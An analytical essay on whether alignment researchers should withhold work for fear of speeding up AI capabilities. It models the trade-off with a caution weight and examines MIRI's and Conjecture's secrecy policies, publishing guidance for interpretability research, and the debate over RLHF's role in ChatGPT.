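# Visible and invisible costs in decisions to withhold alignment research

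## What withholding means and what each error costs

Alignment research is meant to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend and stay under human oversight. Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems more powerful or more useful. Because the two overlap, some researchers and funders hold alignment research back. They fear that a result which helps people control AI will also help people build stronger AI sooner, before anyone knows how to control it. A capabilities spillover, which many writers call a "capabilities externality", is a gain in AI capabilities caused by alignment research.

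Suppose a team working in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it, works out how a language model packs thousands of concepts into a much smaller number of neurons. Auditors could use the finding to check whether a model is deceiving its users. Engineers could use it to design a network that does the same job with half the computing power. The team cannot publish the finding for auditors without also giving it to engineers.

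People who withhold research usually count cheaper AI as a harm because they expect it to shorten timelines, meaning the time until someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of the things a human mind can. Shorter timelines leave less time for alignment research to finish. Someone who thinks faster progress does no damage has no reason to withhold research on these grounds.

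The word "capabilities" is also ambiguous. A chatbot that stops making things up is a safer system and a better product, and companies deploy well-behaved systems more readily. Nearly all successful alignment research has some spillover if usefulness counts as a capability, but a fair amount has almost none if only general skills such as reasoning and planning count. For example, training an image classifier to resist adversarial examples (pictures altered slightly to fool it) tends to lower its ordinary accuracy. Quite a few disputes over whether a project "advances capabilities" are really about which sense of the word to use. The broad sense does no harm as long as people then ask how big the spillover is, which for a more dependable customer-service bot is probably small.

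### Five ways to withhold

The interpretability team, or the people around it, could hold the finding back at several points:

- Not doing the work. A researcher foresees what engineers would do with the finding and picks another topic, so the finding never exists.
- Not funding it. A grantmaker turns the proposal down. The researcher may find money elsewhere, so this blocks less than it seems to.
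- Not publishing it. The team has the result and uses it in its own later work, but nobody outside learns of it.
- Delaying it. The team publishes a year late, say. The auditors wait a year and so do the engineers.
- Sharing it only with a trusted group, for instance by sending a private draft to twenty alignment researchers who promise not to pass it on.

Dropping a project early wastes less time than finishing it and withholding the results, because the researcher can work on something else. If the abandoned project was worth 6 and the replacement is worth 5, the world has lost 1. A team that withholds a finished project has already used the time, and its results can still leak. The risk of a leak is a reason not to start work that would be too dangerous to publish.

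Sharing with a trusted group seems to do the least harm of the five, because few people would build directly on a specialised safety finding and many of them know each other. But the group leaves out newcomers to the field and outside academics who might have spotted a mistake. Unless it includes people at the companies that train the largest models, it also leaves out those who would have to use the method.

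### What each outcome leaves behind

Combine the choice to release or withhold with the two ways the research could turn out, and there are four outcomes.

| | Benefit exceeds harm | Harm exceeds benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Right decision. Leaves a paper and the safety work that builds on it | Wrong release. Leaves a paper, and perhaps a product or a capabilities paper that draws on it |
| Withhold | Wrong withholding. Usually leaves nothing | Right decision. Usually leaves nothing |

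Only the outcomes in the top row produce an event that someone can point to. A wrong release has an author and a date, and it may be cited in the paper that did the damage. People can still argue about how much it mattered, because the engineers might have had the same idea on their own six months later. After a wrong withholding, the auditors go without a tool they have never heard of, and what they lose is the forgone benefit. The decision may leave a trace, such as a rejected application or a draft in someone's folder, but it doesn't show what the auditors would have caught with the tool.

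People can see a mistaken decision to publish but not a mistaken decision to withhold. This difference alone does not establish that they will be over-cautious, because a correct decision to withhold is just as invisible as a mistaken one. Nobody observes the speed-up that did not happen or thanks the team for it. So a researcher who withholds escapes blame when the decision is wrong and gets no credit when it is right, while a researcher who publishes has a paper to show either way. We cannot tell from the table alone whether the incentive to avoid blame or the incentive to earn credit is stronger.

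### The decision rule

Let S be the expected safety benefit of releasing a piece of research and T the expected spillover harm. "Expected" means averaged over the ways things could go, with likelier outcomes counting for more. S and T need a common unit, which could be the change in the probability that advanced AI ends in catastrophe. Releasing is right if

S > T.

Some decision-makers count harm more heavily than an equal benefit. Call the factor by which they do so the caution weight, w. A decision-maker with caution weight w releases only if

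S > wT.

For example, if a project has benefit S = 10 and harm T = 4, releasing it is worth 10 − 4 = +6. A decision-maker who weights harm by w = 3 counts it as 12. Because 12 exceeds the benefit of 10, they block the project, and the world loses the net benefit of 6.

Any weight above 2.5 would have blocked the project, because 2.5 is the ratio of S to T. More generally, a weight w above 1 changes the decision only for projects whose ratio lies between 1 and w. The damage from an excessive weight therefore depends on how many worthwhile projects fall in that range. A weight of 3 would do almost no damage if most alignment papers did twenty times as much good for safety as harm through spillover, but it would do a great deal if most were close calls.

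A weight below 1 produces the opposite error. If the numbers are reversed, so that S = 4 and T = 10, someone with w = 0.3 counts the harm as 3, which is less than S, and releases a project that leaves the world 6 worse off. A researcher who needs a publication has a motive to give the harm too little weight, and so does a company that will sell the improved model. The company may even count part of T as a gain.

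The choice is rarely between full release and nothing, so putting a high weight on harm usually loses less than it would if those were the only options. Suppose the team could share the first project with a trusted group, for a benefit of 5 and a harm of 0.5. Open release is still better, with a net benefit of 6 against 4.5. But the decision-maker with w = 3 scores open release at 10 − 12 = −2 and private sharing at 5 − 1.5 = +3.5, and chooses to share privately. The excess caution loses 1.5 in net benefit, compared with 6 if the team had withheld the project entirely.

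Over-caution is hard to detect from refusals alone, because T already combines two judgements: how much sooner the research would bring powerful AI, and how bad that would be. Someone who thinks each lost month is a disaster will have a very large T, and can refuse the project with w at exactly 1. An onlooker could not tell this refusal from that of someone with modest fears and a weight of 3. Yet the first person disagrees with the onlooker about AI, while the second is misapplying their own estimates (or has some further reason for the extra weight). Outcomes do not separate the two cases well either. A project with S greater than T is worth doing in expectation but can still turn out badly, so a single paper that ended up speeding AI along does not prove that its authors decided badly.

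### The charge of over-caution

In October 2023 a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work, accused the field of having lost its sense of proportion. Its title, *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, mocks people who withhold research. The post criticizes what the author calls individual withdrawal, where people who worry about AI risk each decide alone to stay out of AI work or keep their results to themselves. The author has no general objection to slowing AI down, and leaves government limits and joint agreements between the leading companies out of the criticism.

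The first cost the post lists for withholding alignment research is that the people building the most advanced systems cannot use the results, which widens the gap between alignment researchers and the rest of AI. The research itself also gets worse, because researchers avoid some topics and stop speaking freely even to one another. On this point, the post quotes an insider's admission that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that keeps most of its results private by default, was "overly cautious with infosec".

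If the author is right, the cost that would matter most is the loss of promising alignment research. Working out how to build an aligned general intelligence involves knowing how to build a general intelligence, so such research will tend to have implications for capabilities. Researchers who avoid every such implication will avoid the work that might have succeeded. In the notation above, S and T rise together. A researcher who refuses anything with T above 5 would reject a project with S = 100 and T = 10 but approve one with S = 1 and T = 0.5. That is a worse policy than a weight of 3, which would at least let the first project through.

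It is unclear how tightly S and T are linked. Work on adversarial examples, for instance, is safety work that reduces capabilities. A defender of the post could reply that such work will never solve the main problem. That may be true, but the disagreement is then about what alignment requires, and people who disagree about that will disagree about S for nearly every project on the list.

*I Would Have Solved Alignment* weighs these costs against "a minor slowdown in AI progress". It argues that individual withdrawal cannot bring about a pause, because most of the field does not share the worry and will carry on. The reasoning is good, since people who worry about AI risk make up a small part of AI research and a very large part of alignment research, and their withdrawal therefore takes a much larger share from alignment research. But the paper does not estimate the slowdown, so readers have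 to supply their own figure and decide whether the time gained is worth these costs.

Commenters on the post disagreed about how much safety research has advanced capabilities. One judged that safety researchers' net contribution "effectively rounds to zero". Another thought it clear that some people in the alignment community had already shortened timelines significantly. Both could be roughly right if a few projects caused nearly all the acceleration, but then the average would be a poor guide to the effect of a particular project.

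### Byrnes's reply

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, replying in the comments on the post, found its tone annoying but accepted much of its substance. He agreed that alignment researchers produce better work, faster, when they share information freely, and that publishing only some of it may leave out the part that turns out to be essential. He was less sure that MIRI's secret material counted as alignment research. But he rejected a general verdict, because the costs and benefits differ from one piece of research to the next and people have to weigh them case by case.

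Byrnes also thought the post had missed an option. Some ideas, if true, are ones people will necessarily discover on the way to AGI. He keeps those to himself, perhaps continues thinking about them, and plans to discuss them openly once someone else has published them. He calls not publishing these ideas "a clear win".

Whether withholding is a clear win depends on the rediscovery time, which is how long others would take to find the withheld result on their own. If that is two years, publishing today gives both the engineers and the auditors a two-year head start. Withholding is better if the engineers would have gained more from those two years than the auditors. That is plausible when the safety work that depends on the idea is quick to do once the idea is public. It is much less plausible when the safety work needs many people building on each other's results for a decade, because each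 year of delay then leaves one less year for that work.

In the exchange that followed, the author, who blamed the field's caution partly on loss aversion and status quo bias, wrote that most people would do more good if they "completely struck" the worry about timelines from their thinking. That would set w to zero, which goes well beyond bringing an inflated weight back down to 1. Byrnes called it a really bad plan to hold that shorter timelines are bad and then ignore them in every decision, because some actions shorten timelines massively for a tiny safety benefit, and someone who ignores timelines will not notice which actions those are. The author replied that the trade is a bad one on almost any view of how valuable a slowdown is. If that were true of every project, ignoring T would be a harmless shortcut, but only a few exceptions would make it very harmful, and the post does not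 rule them out.

Byrnes's argument is the stronger one in this exchange, but his method doesn't resolve the original complaint. Someone who weighs each case separately with a caution weight of 3 will make the same mistake every time. Experience does little to correct it. Byrnes described his own decisions about publishing as stressful, and added that "I never know (and never will know) if I'm making the right decisions". Another commenter proposed a cruder rule, that people should worry little about spillovers early in their careers, so that the worry doesn't paralyse them, and become more careful as they advance.

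None of the participants measured w, the weight that researchers or funders actually give to spillover harm. We can't tell from refusals whether w is above 1 in practice, because people with a large T also refuse. If w is above 1, that could still be the right policy, since nobody can take back a published result.

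## Where alignment research has been withheld

People who withhold research seldom announce it, so the handful of known cases come from organisations that published their secrecy rules and from individuals who later wrote about their own choices. We can't infer from these cases how common withholding is or how much is lost on average, and nearly all the testimony comes from people with a stake in whether the decision was right. But the cases include a fair amount of detail about how the rules worked and what people who lived under them thought they had lost.

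### MIRI's closed research programme

In November 2018 Nate Soares, then executive director of MIRI, announced that the institute would make most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Under this policy, described in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI's researchers would now need a reason to publish, rather than the usual reason to withhold. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) noted that AI researchers at the time routinely posted papers on an open repository before anyone had reviewed them, and called MIRI's policy "the most extreme reaction we've seen yet".

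The secrecy covered a programme that MIRI had started in 2017. Its researchers were looking for an alternative to gradient descent whose workings people could follow from the start. Gradient descent trains almost all modern neural networks by making many small automatic adjustments. Outsiders learned the programme's aim and that MIRI wrote much of its code in the programming language Haskell, but not the technical content. Soares set no date for releasing it and wrote of "potentially very long delays", because it can take years to see where an insight leads.

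Soares explained the worry about spillover with two analogies. Interval arithmetic calculates with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, which shows how large the rounding error can be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster. Probability theory can't sort photographs of cats by itself, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. Soares thought MIRI should spread its ideas as widely as it could if they turned out like interval arithmetic, but that publishing might do harm if they turned out like probability theory. He couldn't tell in advance which it would be, and he took that as a reason to wait. He also conceded that the worry matters less if AGI is close, because new theory would then have little time to feed into capabilities.

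Soares also argued that secrecy helped researchers think. He reported that people at MIRI were flinching away from ideas they had not yet checked for capabilities implications, and because checking took a lot of effort, they often never had the ideas at all. They found they could think more freely at closed retreats, where they knew nothing would leave the room. The policy let researchers share ideas with colleagues before checking them, and required the check only before MIRI made them public. Soares therefore expected secrecy to produce more alignment research overall. His evidence was the researchers' own impressions, and he did not compare what open and closed teams produced. The argument is also somewhat circular, because secrecy relieved a reluctance that came from the researchers' existing fear of spillovers.

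Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit and assess researchers, get outside criticism and persuade donors. He also expected MIRI to help other alignment researchers less and to bear the social and practical burden of keeping secrets. The loss to other researchers worried him little, because those who had read MIRI's papers didn't seem to be getting much out of them. He may have been right about the published papers, but nobody outside MIRI could tell whether researchers would have gotten much out of the unpublished work.

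Funding, at least, did not disappear quickly. According to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), donors gave about $6.4 million that year and the institute skipped its winter fundraiser. More than two-thirds came from one large foundation, Open Philanthropy, which could presumably ask questions in private more easily than a small donor could.

In the same document, Soares wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope left to keep it as their main effort. He was unsure whether the fault lay in their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory itself. He did not list secrecy as a possible cause, but it could have contributed, because outside critics often find the flaw in a theory early and MIRI had given up most of its outside critics. We can't know what they would have found.

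In hindsight, the failure makes both the benefits and the risks of publishing look smaller, because an approach that didn't work would have given other alignment researchers little to build on and AI companies little to exploit. The knowledge of what had gone wrong was still worth sharing. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* calls MIRI's secrecy understandable, but says that in some research areas "nobody really knows what they've tried and failed/succeeded at". Secrecy harms a researcher who spends two years repeating a dead end, and that researcher probably never finds out.

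MIRI's later statements don't estimate the losses its secrecy caused or the harm it prevented. When MIRI announced in January 2024 that it would put policy and communications ahead of research, its new chief executive repeated the "largely failed" verdict but did not judge the secrecy. A commenter on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser complained that withheld work made the institute hard for the public to evaluate. An employee answered that MIRI had kept research closed for fear of speeding up AI, but had other reasons for not publishing full lists of its outputs and budgets, chiefly a wish to stay flexible. Speaking personally, the employee also called a research push of 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet", though it had produced "(essentially) nothing".

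### The source of "overly cautious"

The remark that *I Would Have Solved Alignment* quotes against MIRI comes from Thomas Kwa, who worked there from September 2022 to September 2023, part time for the second half. He made it in an online dialogue with two forum users, published as *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). Kwa was talking about his own team, a handful of mostly junior researchers whom Soares mentored for about one week in six. The team formed almost two years after MIRI gave up the programme that the 2018 policy first protected. His remark is therefore good evidence about one small project but much weaker evidence about MIRI's secrecy in general.

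The team worked inside what Kwa called an info bubble. Members could share their own ideas as they saw fit, but they needed Soares's approval to share anything he told them. In practice they couldn't separate the two, because the purpose of the project was to absorb Soares's way of thinking. Before telling an outsider about an idea, they would have had to work out which of his ideas it came from. Kwa said this "really disincentivized us from sharing anything".

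Soares also kept most of his detailed thinking from the team itself, because he considered it close to capabilities insights. As Kwa understood his reasoning, a good team would manage without the information, and the chance of success was too low to justify the risk of sharing it. Kwa thought the same low odds favored sharing, because a stuck team is unlikely to have anything dangerous and needs its mentor's help more. Both arguments have some force because they concern different secrets. The team's lack of progress suggests that its own ideas were safe to share, but it is much weaker evidence that the ideas Soares brought with him were safe.

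The fear behind the rules was that Soares and Yudkowsky had a mindset useful for both alignment and capabilities, and that it would spread from the team to other alignment researchers and then to OpenAI, where it would speed up AI development. Kwa thought they lacked the evidence to believe this. He suggested working in the open until a project produces impressive results and only then going private, because he assumed breakthroughs rarely arrive all at once.

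Kwa could also point to a specific harm, which is rare in this debate. Late in the project, the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, an outside AI safety researcher. Shlegeris found enough problems with their research that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them earlier. If the secrecy rules delayed that conversation, they wasted some months of his work. Kwa was only fairly confident that secrecy hurt the project, and he had many other complaints, including the team's inexperience, the lack of concrete problems and the difficulty of communicating with Soares.

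His teammates did not all agree. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, found the secrecy requirements "basically reasonable" and said he had learned more in those months than at any other time in his life, but he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. Peter Barnett described his own view as between the two. Soares, who had only skimmed the dialogue that Bird Concept and colleagues sent him, did not mention secrecy in his reply, but said he had agreed to mentor the group reluctantly and with little time to give.

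### Conjecture's rules

In 2022 the London alignment company Conjecture published its internal policy on "infohazards", by which it meant information that would bring AGI sooner. The policy assigns every project one of three levels:

- Secret projects have a written list of the individuals who may know about them.
- Private projects are open to named groups, such as Conjecture and one other research organisation.
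- Public projects are open to everyone.

A coordinator, initially the chief executive Connor Leahy, knows about all the secret and private projects. Anyone who leaks on purpose, including senior managers, loses their job, while honest mistakes are treated more leniently.

Conjecture's policy treats code or theory that makes networks train faster as hazardous. It also treats as hazardous letting outsiders know that Conjecture uses, or is even interested in, an already published technique for faster training, because that interest might draw attention to the technique.

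Conjecture justified the tight lists by calculating that a company that tells everyone everything should expect leaks. If each of 30 employees independently has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is about 21% (0.95^30). It rises to 74% if each employee's chance is 99%, and falls to 4% if it is 90%.

The same arithmetic makes research hard to release. Every member must agree before a private project can be made public, and then a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve. Suppose five people are working on something that ought to be public, and each has a 90% chance of recognising this. All five will agree only 59% of the time, before the outsiders have looked at it. In effect, the most worried member decides how cautious the whole group is. Making a project secret is easier. Anyone can ask to start one as secret, the coordinator accepts by default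 and must justify refusing, and the secrecy has no expiry date.

Conjecture knew that its secrecy policy would slow its own research. It acknowledged in the policy that 99% of ideas are "brain food", valuable only when shared. But it judged that some leaks would be disastrous and that nobody could reliably predict which ones. It also hoped that other organisations would adopt similar rules, so that researchers could talk more freely across organisations, each knowing how the other would treat a secret.

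Outsiders can't tell from the policy how it worked in practice. Under its need-to-know rule, people outside a secret project should ideally not know how many such projects exist. That makes sense for preventing leaks, but it also hides any mistaken decision to withhold research from almost everyone who might object.

### Tools for alignment researchers only

Also in 2022, a small group began building language-model tools to speed up alignment research. Many of the 22 respondents to a survey liked the idea of an AI version of their favourite alignment researcher that would comment on drafts. The group released a dataset of alignment writing but kept its methods and most of its tools private, since tools that speed up alignment research would probably speed up capabilities research too. It wanted alignment researchers to get most of the use out of such tools in the first six months after each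 new generation of language models was released.

The rediscovery time was probably short in this case. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and soon anyone could ask a general-purpose assistant to summarise a paper or criticise a draft. If the time was short, the secrecy did little to slow capabilities research, and it deprived some alignment researchers of the tools only briefly.

### A newcomer who changed their mind

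*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* is a 2023 post by a newcomer to the field who was unsure whether to publish an idea. It describes an inconsistency in how people justify releasing their work. While developing an idea, researchers tell themselves that it could matter for alignment, but when the time comes to publish, they tell themselves that it probably isn't good enough to do harm. These justifications conflict because an idea important enough to help might also be important enough to do harm.

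To compare the two, the author borrowed a simple model from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It has three numbers:

- A is the number of safety researchers as a fraction of all AI researchers. Christiano guessed 1% to 10%.
- B is how much a safety researcher speeds up capabilities, compared with someone working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
- C is how many times worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety by a month. He guessed 10.

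In a month of work, safety researchers advance safety by one month and capabilities by A × B months. The ratio of harm to benefit is then A × B × C. If A is 10%, B is 0.1 and C is 10, the ratio is 0.1, so the benefit is ten times the harm. If A is 1%, the benefit is a hundred times the harm. On these guesses, even someone with a caution weight of 3 should approve of typical safety research.

Those figures describe the whole field, but the author needed an answer for a single post. The author redefined the terms to fit one publication and found that real numbers were "essentially impossible to conjure". They concluded that an idea whose safety depends on such unknowns may not be safe to share openly, and decided to show their idea to someone more experienced first.

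Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected in the comments that newcomers "wildly overthink the harms of publishing". He wrote that the worry makes them anxious and more likely to leave the field, and that a first project is very unlikely to be important enough to justify that. He thought that even asking a senior person for approval has a downside, because many people would rather not publish than ask. When the author pointed out that publication is irreversible, Nanda replied that the same is true of almost any internet comment, so irreversibility matters only if the expected harm is large. Another commenter, who believed that the alignment field had sped up AI substantially, still agreed with Nanda, and worried more about experienced researchers who had made progress on the bigger problems.

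The author later added a note at the top of *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* accepting Nanda's criticism. They wrote that they had been too new to judge how hazardous a piece of research was, and so "hellbent" on never advancing capabilities, even indirectly, that it had hurt their progress. They still opposed publishing work that blatantly advances capabilities. They didn't say which ideas they abandoned or how much time they lost. Someone who had left the field altogether would have had little reason to write such a note.

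### A procedure for deciding what to publish

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan (April 2023), tries to set out how researchers should make these decisions. They say publishing lets more people build on the work and helps newcomers enter the field. It also earns researchers recognition, attracts outsiders, and makes authors more careful because others will check their work. They think these benefits justify publishing unless the work advances capabilities more than alignment.

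Hobbhahn and Chan describe three ways interpretability research could advance AI capabilities. A finding could directly show engineers how to build a better network. It could also inspire someone else's capabilities paper, and they knew of two cases where this had happened. Or engineers could use interpretability tools to learn sooner whether a change to a model had worked, and so try more changes. Hobbhahn and Chan also mention some smaller dangers. Companies might train their models to pass a published test for deception, leaving other kinds of deception undetected. Exciting findings might add to the hype around AI, and future AI systems might read about how people check them.

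The estimate should also account for the fact that publication can't be undone, and that most people who read machine learning papers care more about capabilities than alignment. A few findings account for most of the effect, good or bad, so five harmless papers are weak evidence that a major one will be harmless. But researchers should also consider what happens if they don't publish. If people must understand a model's internals to catch it deceiving them, publishing interpretability research may be justified even if it substantially advances capabilities. AI that improves because people understand it may also be safer than AI that improves through scale and trial and error.

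Having weighed all this, the researcher chooses how far the work should travel. Hobbhahn and Chan describe four options:

| Option | Who is likely to read it |
|---|---|
| Private draft | A small trusted circle, usually without newcomers |
| Post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum | The public audience with the highest share of people who care about alignment |
| Preprint | Academics, who rarely count blog posts as research |
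| Conference paper | The widest and most mixed audience |

They add that a post can escape its intended audience if it goes viral, as happened with some of Nanda's work.

They advise caution by default, and the most caution with foundational insights into how networks function. Techniques for detecting something inside a model carry less risk, and another example of a known finding carries very little. They suggest that people who are unsure ask someone senior, but say that beginners without a mentor shouldn't worry much about a first project.

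In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan suspect that the capabilities implications of interpretability are proportional to its usefulness for alignment, which doesn't quite fit the rest of their reasoning. If the harm were always, say, 0.4 times the benefit, every finding would be worth publishing, however foundational. Being more careful with big findings makes sense only if harm grows faster than benefit, or if people should give large harms extra weight. A defender could say that big findings at least deserve a longer look, because a mistake about them matters more. That supports spending more time on the decision, which is a weaker conclusion than keeping the draft private by default.

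The people they invited to comment disagreed widely. One would publish almost all interpretability research, while Soares would have preferred a community that shares freely among its members but not with outsiders. Nanda and another researcher, Stephen Casper, both thought that choosing what to work on matters more than deciding whether to publish it. They argued that work too risky to publish is usually not worth doing when safer projects are available.

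### Commercial secrecy

Companies also hold research back to protect their products, and the two practices can look alike from outside. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules to protect its competitive position, placing a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic.

Withholding research to prevent spillovers differs from withholding it to protect a company's lead in who can use the result in the meantime. If a finding were useful to both auditors and engineers, a team worried about spillovers would try to get it to the auditors and keep it from the engineers. A company guarding its lead would let its own engineers use it immediately while the auditors waited six months. The company would still get the capabilities gain, and much of the delay would fall on safety researchers elsewhere. Because that embargo protects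 a lead, it isn't evidence of too much caution about AI risk.

Motives for withholding research can also be mixed. Soares compared MIRI's secrecy to the "stealth mode" of some start-ups, because both help people concentrate. Any AI company might want Conjecture's ban on leaking code that trains networks faster, whatever it thought about AI risk. A policy's wording won't always show which motive is stronger. An organisation gives better evidence of a safety motive if it shares its unpublished results with safety researchers at rival companies, since a company that only wants to protect its lead has little reason to do so.

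## How capabilities spillovers are noticed and measured

People notice a capabilities spillover when there is visible evidence of it, such as a capabilities paper that cites an interpretability paper, or a company selling a chatbot that it trained with a method from alignment research. Critics can then name the researchers involved. After ChatGPT came out, some named Paul Christiano, who had led much of the early work on RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs.

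A trace shows that alignment research contributed to an advance, but not how much sooner the advance came because of it. A citation may acknowledge a decisive idea or a passing resemblance, and engineers who borrow an idea without citing it leave no trace. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the research, so people can only estimate T, the harm in the decision rule, and most of their estimates are guesses.

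### Rediscovery time

Publishing a finding can accelerate a field by at most the time others would have taken to rediscover it. Suppose a team publishes a finding in January that others would have made by December. In the worst case, the whole field was stuck without it, and publishing brings everything that follows forward by eleven months. The gain can't be larger, because the field would have had the finding in December anyway and gone on from there.

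The actual acceleration is usually far below the limit, because a field is rarely held up by a single problem. If the finding makes training 2% cheaper, engineers save 2% until December, when they would have had the saving anyway. After that, the only remaining head start is whatever they built with the extra money. The limit also applies only to how soon advanced AI arrives. A finding might do harm in other ways, such as by drawing a careless company into the race when no government is ready to regulate it.

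The gap between the leading companies gives a rough idea of how long rediscovery takes. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as writing that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. So a company's secrets seem to give it a lead of only months. But a rival can also catch up by a different route, or by hiring the right person, without rediscovering anything.

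These gaps also concern ideas that many well-paid people are looking for, and an idea that few people are looking for can go unused for longer. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 post that urges alignment researchers not to advance capabilities, gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew about it a few years before it became common knowledge, and AI companies started training models to reason this way only after that.

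### RLHF and ChatGPT

A language model that has only learned to predict text will continue whatever a user types, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. In RLHF, people compare several of the model's outputs, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second model scores higher. The resulting chatbot follows instructions and is less likely to abuse its users, which makes it safer and much easier to sell.

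Christiano started working on RLHF at OpenAI in 2017. He expected simple RLHF to fail on tasks that people can't judge well, and he wanted a working version so that researchers could start addressing those failures. A team under Geoffrey Irving finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019. Christiano then took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for production, and some of his colleagues began applying it to OpenAI's products. He left at the start of 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by February 2023 analysts were describing its user base as the fastest-growing on record.

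Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defended the work a few weeks after the release. He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line", because imitation learning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, worked nearly as well. He expected RLHF to matter more commercially over time, but thought that the more it mattered, the more certain it was that someone else would have developed it. He expected spillovers from safety research to be small in general, since safety researchers are a small fraction of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. He also thought holding RLHF back would partly backfire, because people would underestimate AI for longer and progress would be more abrupt when they found out and began to invest.

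Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied in the comments that he was "very confused" by this. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that no capabilities-focused lab had set up its own RLHF pipeline in the meantime. He excluded Anthropic because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as $10 billion of extra investment.

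Christiano first called the $10 billion figure totally unreasonable. He argued that if people credited every important event in AI with an effect that large, the effects would add up to far more than there was to explain. But Habryka was putting total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made $10 billion only 2% to 5% of it, and Christiano then said he was probably happy to agree. They also converted the money into time. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka thought the money was going more directly into building AGI than most AI investment does, and he gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

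Habryka's and Christiano's final estimates differed by a factor of four to eight, which is much closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. But both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, not RLHF alone. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF's share at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try.

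Much later, Christiano added a footnote estimating his own effect. He would "wildly guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, but not the top 10. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The last two estimates are at least consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

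Much of the dispute is about what OpenAI would have done without RLHF. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano compared two OpenAI models from 2022, text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, and text-davinci-002, which was trained by imitation. He had seen comparisons that found only modest differences between them. However, another commenter pointed out that text-davinci-002 seems to have imitated the outputs that human reviewers rated highest. If so, the comparison measures what one training algorithm added, but leaves out whatever OpenAI gained from the wider project of collecting and learning from people's ratings.

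Habryka's evidence was Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to Bing in February 2023 and that became notorious for its hostility to users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued that, if they were right, the next-best method had produced something "economically unviable". Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just done a poor job, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

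Habryka seems right that RLHF mattered to the product. Its main advantage may be that it prevents terrible answers, which matters a great deal to companies but barely shows up in standard accuracy tests. Christiano has the better argument about timing, because once chatbots were worth billions, many people had a reason to work out how to make them behave well. He named John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, as someone who would have done RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka objected that Schulman also cared about safety, so his example couldn't show what people without that motive would have done.

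Christiano also conceded that developing RLHF early had helped less than he had hoped. He had wanted researchers to be able to move on to more ambitious methods, but most of those methods didn't work well on models as small as GPT-3. He had underestimated the size they needed by about two orders of magnitude. Alignment researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that work with smaller models. He called this the most compelling argument against the work's impact. It weakens the case for the project even if the acceleration was only a few days.

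### Whether small accelerations compound

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replies directly to Christiano. It questions whether someone else would soon have done the same work, because few researchers were at the cutting edge and there was little market pressure on them before ChatGPT. It also argues that even a slightly earlier advance can have large effects later, since progress is roughly exponential for long stretches, and that small accelerations add up if every alignment researcher excuses one. The paper therefore wants the case for advancing capabilities to be overwhelming before anyone acts on it.

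A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind objected to the post's point about exponential growth. In the post's graph, the supposedly small early gain equaled the progress everyone else would make in a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe. And if progress really is exponential, compounding does not add to the acceleration, which is just the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same gain.

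One author answered with an example in which a discovery brings in an extra $2 billion of investment when total investment is $100 billion, and both grow by 20% a year. After ten years the extra has grown to about $12 billion, but it is still 2% of the total, which has grown to about $620 billion. At 20% a year, investment takes about 40 days to grow by 2%, so every later milestone comes about 40 days early, whether it is one year away or ten.

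Another commenter asked whether the claim would hold if growth were faster than exponential. It wouldn't if the pace of progress depends only on how advanced the field already is, because a sudden gain then saves exactly the time the field would have taken to make the same progress. For a small gain to have a growing effect, it has to change something else, such as the number of companies taking part. Habryka worried more about this kind of change than about the weeks saved, because he thought regulation would be much harder to pass with both Google and Microsoft racing.

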